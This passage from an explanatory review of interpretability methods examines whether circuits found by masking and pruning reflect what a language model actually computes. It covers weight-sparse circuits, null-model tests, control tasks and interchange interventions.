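The researchers then tested whether such edges help their own band more than others. They started with a core of edges found in all five conditions and added the edges found for only one band. Accuracy on other bands rose 81% to 97% as much as accuracy on the band the edges came from. A somewhat larger core, shared by most bands, recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in the four larger models. The researchers conclude that ACDC draws from a set of interchangeable subgraphs that all carry out the same computation.

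This is closer to the results of Chen and colleagues than the two papers' titles suggest. Both papers find that the circuits have few edges in common, and that a small set of shared edges, run alone, reproduces most of the circuits' performance. They differ mainly on whether circuits with different edges count as different mechanisms.

Moving a circuit to another band can't settle this, because two different methods of copying could both work for rare and common words. The researchers got better evidence by swapping internal activations between bands and finding them interchangeable. They also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed that the rules relied on different components. The same analysis then detected that difference, so it can recognize separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

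Whether a circuit appears to work also depends on whether it is evaluated as a set of components or a set of edges. Some evaluations keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected edges. A list of components may therefore perform well because the evaluation restores many connections that the search removed.

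It isn't clear that circuits overlap much more in components than in edges after accounting for chance. The two IOI circuits with 4.1% edge overlap shared 64% of their components, but they used 68% and 73% of all components, and two random selections of those sizes would overlap by about 54%.

In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) found a similar problem with rankings of attention heads. They trained transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs and compared circuits from an ordinary model with circuits from one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The overlap between groups of connections was low, sometimes close to a random baseline, but the sets of ten top-scoring heads overlapped much more.

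The full paper reports that the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally scored heads at random, although an abstract from July 2026 described the set of selected heads as stable. A fixed tie-breaking rule can create agreement by itself. If the same 40 heads are tied in both models and the rule always takes the ten with the lowest numbers, the two lists will match even if the models have nothing else in common. The study also compares differently trained models, so it doesn't show how many circuits one model contains. For that question, the shared cores in the Pythia models are better evidence of stability.

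### What many witnesses imply about use

Suppose M circuits pass a test and at most one of them describes the model's own mechanism. If a search is no more likely to find that circuit than any other, its chance of finding it is at most 1/M. For the first XOR network, which has 85 perfect circuits, this limit is about 1%. A search could do better if it were more likely to find circuits that the model uses, but a high test score doesn't show that the search has this tendency.

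Most searches select for small circuits, which helps only if the model's own mechanism is small. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simpler explanations didn't narrow the candidates to one in their networks. They also question whether we should reject an entirely different explanation because it needs one more neuron.

There can be more witnesses than mechanisms, however. In the toy network with components A and B, three masks compute max(0, x). All three keep the route through A, and two also keep one edge of the broken route through B, which has no effect, so the three witnesses share a single working route. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some edges in their circuits may be noise of this sort. If many are, two circuits can overlap very little and still share the edges that compute the function.

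A model may also use several circuits at once, as in Wang and colleagues' example of two identical circuits side by side. Chen and colleagues believe something like this happens in GPT-2 small, and they describe the different circuits as active during normal operation, not just as backups. But they tested each circuit with everything else set to zero, which isn't normal operation. The claim that a model uses many circuits needs the same kind of evidence as the claim that it uses one.

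Méloux and colleagues point out that we may not need a unique explanation if our goal is to predict or control a model, since two incompatible circuits could both be good enough for that. But if we want to know how the model works, finding many subnetworks that pass the same test is a reason to look for a test that fewer of them can pass.

Their other experiments include such a test. They began with a logical formula for XOR, assigned its intermediate steps to neurons, and swapped those neurons' activations between runs of the otherwise intact network. An assignment passed if the output always changed as the formula predicted. In the second XOR network, which had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations, only four of 56 formulas passed the swapping test, with 12 assignments in total.

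The 12 assignments also have a lot in common. Two of the four formulas are the same rule in different notation, and every assignment uses the same neuron to detect that both inputs are 1. In larger networks, however, many assignments passed even this test. The median number rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one.

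## Found subnetworks compared with the model they came from

Researchers can check whether a found circuit differs from the intact model in how it works by running both on the same prompts and comparing what happens inside them. This is fairly easy in one line of work, where the circuits are small enough to examine part by part.

### Circuits small enough to read

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix, gradually reducing the number kept over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons. These zeros are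 part of the intact model, unlike those a mask adds later.

The researchers then wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they trained a mask over nodes. A node is much smaller than an attention head: it is one neuron, one channel of a head's query, key or value, or one number that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Nodes outside the circuit are fixed at their average over the training data. The search stops at the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They ran 256 searches with different settings for each pairing of model and task.

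When the models performed equally well on ordinary code, the sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as a dense model's. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One early neuron responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

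Gao and colleagues also removed a circuit's nodes from the unpruned model and left everything else running, which made the loss on the task much worse. The model must rely on those nodes, though possibly for something other than what they do in the circuit.

A second check gives stronger evidence that the full model uses the subnetwork. In the circuit for closing nested lists, one head averages an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens, and a later head tests whether the average is high enough for a double closing bracket. If the full model works this way, long lists should dilute the signal. Two open brackets give an average of 0.1 among 20 tokens, but only 0.02 among 100. The unpruned model did fail on long nested lists, and the failures tracked the activation of the channel that carries the average. Unmatched brackets in a code comment caused the opposite error.

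Dilution also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the weakness isn't unique to sparse models. But nobody has shown that the dense models count brackets in the same way, so several mechanisms may share the failure. The link between the failure and the channel's activation is more specific evidence.

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because the circuits looked simple, and interpreted them by hand. They concede that their circuits don't fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing, a stricter test in which any node outside the circuit can take any value it has on real data, not just its average. They defend mean ablation by arguing that pushing a model into unusual states should hurt its performance much more often than help it. That is plausible for an ablation chosen at random, but a search tries many ablations and keeps the ones that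 help.

### A circuit for a nonsense task

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, Jacob Drori (2026) repeated the work with small models trained on simple stories, as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program. The main result was mostly the same. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model, this time counted in nodes. On the third, two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable.

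One task was to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and "when mia was at the park," with "she". Drori then changed the targets to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A model would not learn this pattern from the training stories. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which means a probability of roughly 95% for the target word. The original task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

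We can reject the claim that the full model uses the nonsense circuit by running the full model, since we have no reason to expect it to predict these words. The experiment shows that the search can find a faithful-looking circuit of 30 nodes even when the model doesn't do the task, so finding one is weak evidence that the model uses it. A circuit of 10 nodes may be better evidence, since the nonsense task needed three times as many. Drori finds the difference somewhat reassuring but still considers 30 nodes very few.

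A rough count makes the result less surprising. The prompts use only ten names, so sorting them into two groups takes at most 10 bits. Picking two output words, even from a vocabulary of 50,000, takes about 31 more, so the task requires at most about 41 bits. A two-layer model of width 1,024 with the usual proportions has about 22,500 nodes. Choosing 30 of them takes about 330 bits, and choosing only 10 takes about 120, which is still more than the task requires. As before, the number of masks is only an upper limit on how many different functions they can produce.

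Like the real task, the nonsense task sorts names by gender. The model has presumably learned to separate male from female names, and the mask may only have to connect that distinction to two new words. If so, the mask combines learned parts into a computation that the intact model doesn't perform. Splitting the names at random would show how much the search depends on what the model has already learned, but Drori doesn't report such a test.

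### Parts that change their role

A mask leaves the kept weights unchanged, but it can change the activations that pass through them. One circuit for the real pronoun task has a single attention head, which in the full model attends from the last token to the name. Like the three-edge IOI circuit, this circuit omits all of its head's query and key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token.

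The circuit still gets the right answer because its value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. The prompt "when rita went to the woods," has seven tokens, counting the comma. Equal attention to each token passes on one seventh of the signal from "rita" and almost nothing else, which is enough to choose "she". Someone who studied only the circuit would miss the step in which the model finds the name.

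Equal attention doesn't always indicate a problem. The bracket-counting head described by Gao and colleagues also averages over the text, and the failures on long lists suggest that it does this in the unpruned model too.

Drori gives three examples of single nodes that behave differently in the circuit than in the full model. The first is negative on female names in the circuit and positive on male names in the full model. This is the least troubling case, because the node's value appears to be higher for male names in both, so a constant shift could account for the change.

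The other two cases are harder to explain away. In a circuit for a simplified indirect object identification (IOI) task, one node is positive at the end of the prompt only if the first person named is female, and it lowers the score for "him". In the full model, the node's value there doesn't depend on the first name at all, so it can't serve that function. In a circuit for punctuation, one node separates questions from statements, but in the full model its value at the end of a sentence doesn't predict whether the sentence was a question or a statement.

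Drori also looked for nodes missing from the circuits by ablating each node of the full model separately and ranking the nodes by the damage. The circuits contained few of the highest-ranked nodes. This may not be a flaw in the circuits, because the activations of the missing nodes often made no sense. Drori suspects that these nodes mainly keep the model's activations in their normal range.

### Two rules that fit the same prompts

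The simplified IOI task uses prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". Drori searched for circuits using only prompts with one male and one female name. Two rules always give the right pronoun on such prompts. The first outputs the pronoun that fits the first name, and the second outputs the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name. The rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. For "when leo went to the shop, peter urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her".

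The full model, a sparse one of width 3,072, was right on 89% of mixed prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule, which always fails on same-gender prompts. Drori then ran the search 100 times with different random starting masks and data orders. In 77 runs, the circuit reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they had found the second rule.

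New prompts of the original kind wouldn't have exposed the error, because both rules give the correct answers to them. Adding same-gender prompts to the search would have exposed it, but a researcher would have to think of the second rule to know to add them.

The second rule may still be present in the full model in a weak form. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that the two names contribute separately to the log-odds of the right pronoun. On mixed prompts the contributions add up, and on same-gender prompts they oppose each other:

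$$a+b=\ln\frac{0.89}{0.11}\approx 2.09,\qquad a-b=\ln\frac{0.81}{0.19}\approx 1.45$$

This gives a ≈ 1.77 for the first name and b ≈ 0.32 for the second. On this reading, the search often picked out a minor influence in the full model and made it the whole mechanism of the subnetwork. Other differences between the two kinds of prompt could also explain the gap, and the post reports no test of this.

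### How ablation can produce the right answer

Cancellation can cause this. Suppose that after a male name, one node raises the score for "him" by 1 and another lowers it by 1. The two effects cancel in the full model, but if a mask cuts the second node, the score depends on the name. It still does if the second node is replaced with its average, because a constant can't cancel an effect that varies. Cancellation could also explain why the IOI node tracked the first name only in the circuit.

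Effects can also cancel among the removed nodes. If cutting one node raises the right answer's score by 2 and cutting another lowers it by 2, cutting both leaves the score unchanged, so the search can drop both even though each matters to the full model. In a comment on the post, a researcher who splits models' weights into simpler parts reports seeing similar problems in that work. The commenter argues that, with enough nodes to choose from, a search can reach almost any result by removing sets of important nodes whose effects cancel in the right way. This resembles the subset sums in the strong lottery ticket proofs, except that here the search chooses which effects to remove. One proposed remedy is to vary the ablated set at random or let an adversary choose it. *Interpreting language model parameters* uses a related approach.

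Normalization offers another route. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by the stream's overall size. If x is the residual stream, with d entries, and w is the direction that favours the right word, that word's advantage is

$$\frac{w\cdot x}{r(x)},\qquad r(x)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i^2}$$

Suppose 40 nodes in the full model each contribute 0.25 to $w\cdot x$, and r is 20. The advantage is 10/20 = 0.5. A circuit that keeps four of these nodes contributes only 1, but if removing everything else shrinks r to 2, the advantage is still 0.5, so the four nodes seem to have the same effect as all 40.

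Drori confirmed that the residual stream is smaller in the pruned model just before the final normalization. Gao and colleagues introduced another source of amplification by fitting a scale and shift to their circuits' final scores. They did this because the pruned models were often badly calibrated, and they write that it's unclear whether the step is principled.

A natural fix is to freeze the normalization, so the circuit divides by the full model's r on the same prompt. In the example, the advantage would then be 1/20 = 0.05, and the search would have to add nodes. When Drori froze every normalization layer, the circuits became much larger at the same loss.

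On the simplified IOI task, freezing produced circuits that generalized better to same-gender prompts in the model of width 3,072 but worse in the model of width 1,024. This surprised Drori, who suggests only the choice of search settings as an explanation. All 100 runs in each condition shared one set of tuned settings, so a lucky or unlucky set could have shifted them all together. Freezing removes the amplification but doesn't prevent cancellation, and the second rule still solves the task perfectly on the prompts used for the search.

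### How far the results reach

Drori's models have only two layers and at most 1.4 million nonzero weights. The forum post covers three narrow tasks and includes code, but it has not been formally peer reviewed. So far these failures are known only for Drori's own circuits, and nobody seems to have repeated the tests on the circuits that Gao and colleagues published.

Drori also used a different ablation, zero ablation, because it usually gave smaller circuits at the same loss. He later wrote that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Another commenter had generally found that mean ablation gives smaller circuits, but thought the post showed the changes of role very clearly. Gao and colleagues don't appear to have published a formal reply, and the abstract of their conference version still claims to validate the circuits "with considerable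 rigor".

Methods other than masking can have similar problems. Drori called for the same scrutiny of attribution graphs, which trace influence through a simpler stand-in for part of the model, but expected them to be more faithful because their pruning doesn't directly optimize the final loss. The stand-in can still misrepresent how the model works. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model with a known mechanism, where one kind of stand-in matched the model's behaviour but replaced a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations.

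Drori blames the pruning algorithm and says the results provide little evidence about weight-sparse training itself. Some later evidence favours weight-sparse training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights in these models, including Drori's, without first extracting a circuit for a task. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

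Sheng and Fu also removed components from a sparse model, choosing those that appeared in its circuits for combined proofs but not in its circuits for the simple proof steps involved. This lowered the model's accuracy on the combined proofs and largely preserved it on the simple ones. At least in this case, pruning had found components that the model needed specifically for the harder task.

It is not yet known whether sparse models still have smaller circuits under a more faithful search. The closest test is on image models. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained vision transformer and retrained the rest. For each of 100 image classes, Zhang used mean ablation to search for a small set of nodes that reproduces the model's decisions about that class.

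This search differs from Gao and colleagues' search in three ways. It targets the model's own decision, including its mistakes, because training on the correct labels rewards a circuit for fixing the model's errors. Each normalization layer divides by at least the value it uses in the full model, so removing nodes can't amplify the remaining ones. Zhang also compares only circuits that agree equally well with their models.

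Under these rules, the sparse models' circuits had no fewer nodes than the dense models' circuits. A dense model's circuit had 15.0% of the nodes on average, and the circuits of models pruned by the main method had 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more. The sparse circuits contained about three and nine times fewer weights than the dense ones, but only because the sparse models had fewer weights everywhere. Without the limit on normalization, the sparse circuits would also have appeared to have fewer nodes.

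The last two findings suggest how part of a 16-fold difference in edges could arise without simpler computation, but they don't show that it did. Zhang removed weights from a finished model, whereas Gao and colleagues trained theirs to be sparse, which could change how the computation is organized. Drori also found smaller circuits when counting nodes, but used zero ablation and, in the main comparison, did not prevent normalization from amplifying activations.

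Zhang also tested whether the model depends on the circuits. Zhang removed 70% of the weights without retraining, then restored some of the removed weights that had been in a class's circuit in the dense model. This reversed most of the damage to the model's confidence in that class, far more than restoring the same number of weights elsewhere did.

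## Comparing a found circuit with circuits found by chance

Zhang's last result is informative because restoring the same number of weights elsewhere did far less. A similar comparison can make an existence claim informative. The claim that a network contains a faithful circuit of 40 edges is hard to refute. A more testable claim is that the circuit is smaller than those the same search finds in networks without the mechanism, which would be false if the search found circuits just as small there. The comparison also gives an estimate of P(E | not U), the probability that a search succeeds in a network that doesn't use such a circuit.

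This comparison requires a null model, a network or circuit that lacks the claimed mechanism and goes through the same analysis. The null hypothesis is usually that the found circuit is no better than one from the null model. Researchers reject this hypothesis if the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the hypothesis were true, is small, typically below 5%.

### Five tests on known circuits

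*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applied five statistical tests to six circuits from earlier research. Two are correct by construction, because the tool Tracr built their networks from short programs. The other four come from trained transformers. The IOI circuit and a "greater-than" circuit for completing years are both in GPT-2 small. The induction circuit, in a two-layer model, continues repeated text. For example, it completes "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The docstring circuit, in a four-layer model, fills in variable names in Python documentation.

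The equivalence test compares the circuit with the full model on each prompt. If Δ is the circuit's score minus the model's, the null hypothesis is

$$\left|P(\Delta>0)-\tfrac12\right|<0.1$$

so each should beat the other about half the time. The statistic is how far the circuit's observed share of wins lies from one half. All four circuits from trained models failed. The IOI circuit beat the model on 24% of prompts, and the others on 3% to 10%. The test ignores margins, so a circuit that falls slightly short on every prompt does as badly as one that gets everything wrong.

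For the independence test, Shi and colleagues removed the circuit and scored the rest of the network. They tested the null hypothesis that these scores are statistically independent of the full model's scores, using the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, which also detects non-linear relationships. To find out how large this statistic gets by chance, they repeatedly shuffled the model's scores among the prompts. The induction circuit passed, with a p-value of 0.67, and the other three failed, with p-values of 0.01 or less. Failure doesn't necessarily mean that the rest of the network can do the task. If some prompts are harder for every part of the network, the two sets of scores will rise and fall together anyway.

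Both of these tests pass a circuit if they fail to reject the null hypothesis, which is more likely with few prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often the tests miss a real difference.

The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges. The researchers measured how much removing one edge changes the circuit's score on average. They then added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and measured the change again. The null hypothesis is that removing the original edge has a larger effect than removing an added one more than 90% of the time, so rejecting it means the edge is unnecessary. The induction circuit passed. The IOI and greater-than circuits failed, and could lose about 20% and 50% of their edges, respectively, with little effect on faithfulness. The paper is inconsistent about the docstring circuit. The circuit passes in the main text,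 but according to the appendix, fewer than half of its edges matter significantly more than the added ones.

The remaining two tests use random circuits, which the researchers built by following random paths from input to output until they had enough edges. For the sufficiency test, let F be the average squared gap between a circuit's score and the model's. The null hypothesis is

$$P\bigl(F(M,C^*)<F(M,C^r)\bigr)\le 0.9$$

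where M is the model, C* is the circuit under test and Cʳ is a random one. The statistic is how often C* wins against 100 random circuits, and it takes 96 wins to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. All four circuits were significantly more faithful than fairly large random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits beat random circuits 90% of the size of the full model, and the other two beat random circuits 30% of its size.

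The partial necessity test compares the damage from removing C* with the damage from removing a random circuit of the same size. The null hypothesis is that removing C* does more damage at most 90% of the time, and the statistic is again the share of comparisons in which it does. All four circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the network, but the docstring circuit failed when they could come from anywhere in the model.

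Under resample ablation, but not zero ablation, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the whole model in the IOI and greater-than tasks. Resampling the whole model gives its output on the corrupted prompt, which may favour neither answer, whereas the parts outside the circuit may favour the wrong one. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it.

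### Why random circuits are a weak comparison

Shi and colleagues note that none of their tests requires a search over circuits. This saves compute, but it also makes the sufficiency test easy to pass for any circuit that came from a search. Suppose we draw a million random circuits, keep the most faithful, and compare it with 100 new random circuits. By symmetry, the most faithful of all 1,000,100 circuits has a 99.99% chance of being among the first million, so the chosen circuit is almost always more faithful than all 100 new ones, whether or not the model uses any of these circuits. Testing on new prompts doesn't help if some circuits really are more faithful than others.

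For example, Christopherson and colleagues searched an untrained network and found masks that would easily pass a test against their random masks, although the intact network had no mechanism for recognizing clothes.

Making the random circuits larger is of limited help, because even large ones can lack an edge that the task needs. If a task depends on 100 particular edges and a random circuit includes each edge independently with a probability of 90%, the circuit includes all 100 with a probability of only about 1 in 38,000.

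A fairer comparison runs the same search on the null model. *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) shows how much this matters, though it studies concepts rather than circuits. For each of 175 concepts, such as animals or emotions, the researchers took 50 words and searched for the dimension of a language model's internal vectors whose sign best separates those words from the rest of the vocabulary. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. In four models, the best dimension scored 0.85 to 0.88 on average.

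The scores should be compared with the best scores the search finds for random words, not with 0.5, because the search picks the best of several thousand dimensions. With 50 words, the share of positive signs in a dimension typically differs from 50% by about 7 percentage points by chance. In the most extreme dimension, it will differ by about 25 points, which gives a score of about 0.62. Nalagatla and colleagues ran the same search on 100 sets of 50 random words, and 95% of the best scores were below a threshold of 0.63 to 0.65, depending on the model. The real concepts still score much higher, but the search would produce over a quarter of their apparent advantage over 0.5 from random words.

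### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis identified places in the salmon's brain where activity appeared to predict the emotional situation. It had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. For example, if 10,000 places each have a 5% chance of being a false positive, we should expect about 500 false positives.

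*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for similar failures in AI research, in which a full analysis finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. It lists examples from several methods, including circuit discovery and causal abstraction, which matches a network's internal states to the steps of an algorithm.

The paper proposes a direct test. Researchers create B null models, run the same method on each of them, and score every result with the same statistic T. For circuits, T could be faithfulness. The p-value is

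$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\;T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{1+B}$$

where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score in the trained model and the numerator counts the null models that do at least as well. With 99 null models and none as good, p = 1/100 = 0.01. If four are as good, p = 0.05. The formula adds 1 to both numbers because it counts the trained model as one of the group. If the trained model were no different from the null models, each of the 100 would be equally likely to rank first.

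The paper demonstrates the test with ordinary probes on the language encoder BERT. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing at predicting whether a film review was positive. But on no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Even random vectors distinguish one word from another, so a probe can learn which words appear in positive reviews. In a second experiment on parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. This fits Cao and colleagues' comparison of pretrained and random encoders, where random layers also did well on parts of speech.

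### What each null model rules out

The conclusion depends on what the null model has in common with the trained one. The paper lists several options, including these four:

| Null model | What it keeps | What a clearly better result in the trained model rules out |
|---|---|---|
| All weights reset | Architecture, prompts and search | These are enough to produce the result |
| Some layers reset | The learned weights elsewhere, such as the word embeddings | The result comes entirely from the weights that were kept |
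| Partly trained checkpoint | Everything learned up to that point | The earlier training is enough |
| Shuffled labels | The whole trained model | The search could fit arbitrary answers equally well |

A found circuit can usefully be compared with circuits from a checkpoint saved just before the model learns the task. At that point, the model may already have heads that recognize names or detect repetition. If a search finds an equally good circuit there, such a circuit can exist without the ability it is supposed to explain.

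Comparisons with untrained networks also need a suitable score. The standard faithfulness score divides by the difference between the model's results on normal and corrupted prompts, and that difference is close to zero if the model can't do the task. KL divergence can be misleading because an untrained network tends to give similar predictions for every prompt, so a nearly empty circuit may match them well. Accuracy on the task avoids both problems. Search settings tuned only on the trained model also put the null models at a disadvantage.

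*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing such a test "a low bar". One reason is that several incompatible explanations can pass. In its example, as in the model with two identical circuits that Wang and colleagues imagined, either of two nodes is enough for the task. Each node alone gets the same score as both together, so comparisons with null models can't distinguish the three circuits. Preferring smaller circuits still leaves two candidates, because the nodes are interchangeable.

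Another reason concerns the likelihood ratio. Suppose none of 99 random networks yields a circuit as good as the trained model's. The chance that a random network yields one is then unlikely to exceed 3%, because at 3% we would see 99 failures in a row only about 5% of the time. In the earlier invented example, a researcher started out 30% confident that the model used the circuit, and the search had a 90% chance of succeeding even if the model didn't use it. If we replace that 90% with 3%, a successful search raises her confidence to 93% instead of 31%.

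But the 3% holds only for random networks. It may be far too low for a trained network that has the right parts but doesn't combine them as the mask does. The same concern applies to the random encoders of Cao and colleagues.

### Control tasks

Another approach is to keep the trained network and change the task. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks for probes in 2019. In a control task for parts of speech, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing the labels. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with low selectivity is probably learning the labels itself.

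Unlike shuffling the labels separately for every prompt, a control task lets researchers test the result on new sentences, because each word has the same label in every sentence. Separate shuffling leaves no rule to learn, so even a search that memorizes its prompts perfectly will do no better than chance on new ones.

Applying the method to circuits means searching for a mask that makes the model give arbitrary but consistent answers. Drori's nonsense task came close, although it still involved sorting names by gender. A fully arbitrary task is a weaker control in one respect, because the model is less likely to have learned parts that suit it. The most demanding control is a task that the model doesn't perform but that could use the same parts as the real task.

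### Controls in an animacy study

Recent circuit studies often combine several controls. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) studied whether a model expects a living agent or an inanimate cause. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word like "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for a word like "storm". The researchers used EAP-IG to rank the edges of four language models, including GPT-2 small, and for each kept the smallest circuit they tested that reached 85% faithfulness. These circuits contained 1.74% to about 13% of the edges.

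Random circuits of the same size scored 86 to 94 percentage points lower on faithfulness. This is again the weak comparison, because the random circuits didn't come from a search.

A second comparison is more demanding because its alternatives all come from highly ranked edges, which are more likely to matter than edges chosen at random from the whole network. When Punzo and colleagues ablated the 20 highest-ranked edges in the full model, faithfulness fell to between 1% and 6%. They then ablated 100 other sets of 20 edges, drawn from those ranked 21st to 200th, and even the most damaging set left faithfulness at 75% or 76%. Treating the 100 sets as nulls gives p = 1/101, or about 0.01, for each model.

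So the models depend on these 20 edges far more than on the alternatives, but the edges may not be specific to animacy. The two versions of each prompt differ only in the verb, and one of the most important edges runs from the input to the first MLP layer. If the 20 edges include most of the routes by which the verb enters the network, cutting them would remove the difference between the prompts, regardless of how later layers use it.

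Punzo and colleagues also removed the 20 edges and repeated the search to look for a backup circuit. None of the circuits they found had a faithfulness above 6%. This adds little to the ablation result, because the faithfulness of the whole remaining network was barely higher.

### When both networks contain a circuit

Suppose researchers search GPT-2 small for the smallest IOI circuit that gets 95% of fresh prompts right, and find one with 40 edges. They then reset all the weights 99 times and run the same search on each random network. Every search succeeds, but the circuits have between 310 and 620 edges, with a median of 400. (All these numbers are invented.)

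The existence of an accurate circuit is then no evidence of a mechanism, because all 100 random networks contain one. The circuit's size is informative, though, because no random network has one as small as the trained model's (p = 0.01 with size as the statistic). Specifying the trained model's 40 edges out of GPT-2 small's 32,491 takes about 440 bits, while specifying 400 edges in a random network takes about 3,100. The trained model's mask therefore needs about 2,700 fewer bits, which suggests that training put something useful for the task into the weights.

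We still don't know whether the model combines those parts as the circuit does. As a control, the researchers could search the trained model for a circuit that gives the wrong answer, the repeated name, on the same prompts. The full model almost always chooses the right name, so it doesn't perform this task.

If the opposite task needs only 45 edges, the original 40 are no longer impressive, because the trained weights contain small circuits even for a task the model doesn't perform. This could well happen, since GPT-2 small has heads that lower the right name's score, and a mask could keep mainly those. If the opposite task needs 300 edges, only the task the model performs has a small circuit. That is better evidence that the model uses the 40-edge circuit, because we would expect this result if the model already combined those parts to choose the right name.

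## Evidence that the model uses the circuit

Controls like the opposite task compare one masked network with another. The claim that a model uses a circuit is about the intact network, and it can be tested there. If the model uses the circuit to perform a task, the circuit's parts should hold the values in the intact model that the researchers' account assigns to them. Changing one of these values should change the output as the account predicts. Removing the circuit should harm performance on the task, and on new kinds of input the circuit should fail on the same inputs as the model. A circuit that the model doesn't use can pass any one of these tests, but usually for a different reason each time, so passing several is better evidence than passing one.

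### Values inside the intact model

The simplest test is to run the model without a mask and record what the circuit's parts do. Suppose someone claims that component A of the toy network holds max(0, x). On the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2, A returns 0, 0, 1 and 2, as claimed. The two zeros would refute a claim that A holds |x|. Some nodes in Drori's pruned circuits fail this test because they carry different information in the full model.

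A part can also hold the right values without affecting the output. For example, we could add a component C to the toy network that also computes max(0, x), but give its edge to the output a weight of zero. Removing C would not change the function the network computes. Recorded values can therefore refute a claim that the network uses a part, but they give the claim little support until someone changes the values and checks the output.

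### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention takes a value from the network's run on one input, the source, and inserts it into the run on another, the base. To predict the result, researchers need an account in the form of an algorithm with named intermediate values, each assigned to some part of the network. The test then has five steps:

1. Run the algorithm on the source and note the intermediate value.
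2. Run the algorithm on the base, but with the noted value in place of its own. The result is the prediction.
3. Run the network on the source and record the activation of the part assigned to that value.
4. Run the network on the base, replace the part's activation with the recorded one, and let everything downstream run as usual.
5. Compare the network's output with the prediction.

The share of base and source pairs for which the two agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

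Two accounts of the toy network both give |x| for every input, so ordinary runs can't distinguish them. In the first, A holds max(0, x), B holds max(0, −x), and the network adds them. In the second, A holds the sign of x, and the network returns x if the sign is positive and −x otherwise. We can test them by running the network on the base input −3 while replacing A's value with the one it has on the source input 2. Under the first account, the output should be 2 + 3 = 5. Under the second, it should be −3, because the network returns x unchanged when the sign is positive. The network returns 5, which refutes the second account. The result is also good evidence for the first, because the network doesn't normally return 5 for either input.

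Researchers studying the IOI task have looked for a value inside the model that records the order of the names. According to Wang and colleagues, heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and name mover heads use this signal to find and copy the other name. If one value carries the signal, we can take it from a run on "John and Mary went out, John gave a drink to" and insert it into a run on "Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to". The model should then answer "John", which it almost never does without the insertion.

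Such a value may be spread over many neurons. Researchers often assume that it lies along a direction v in the space of activations, where v is a vector of length 1. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and the source, the swap changes $h_b$ to

$$h_b+\bigl(v^{\top}h_s-v^{\top}h_b\bigr)\,v$$

which replaces the activation's component along v and leaves the rest alone. A method called distributed alignment search (DAS) finds v by gradient descent, adjusting it until the network's outputs after the swap match the algorithm's predictions. This brings back the earlier problem, because the result is now an existence claim about directions. DAS confirms that some direction passes the test.

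### Directions that activate a dormant path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a small network in which a direction passes although the network doesn't use it. The network has three hidden units with no ReLU. For an input x, they hold

$$h_1=x,\qquad h_2=0,\qquad h_3=x$$

and the output is $2h_2+h_3$, which equals x. All the information passes through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ has no connection to the output, and $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero on real inputs.

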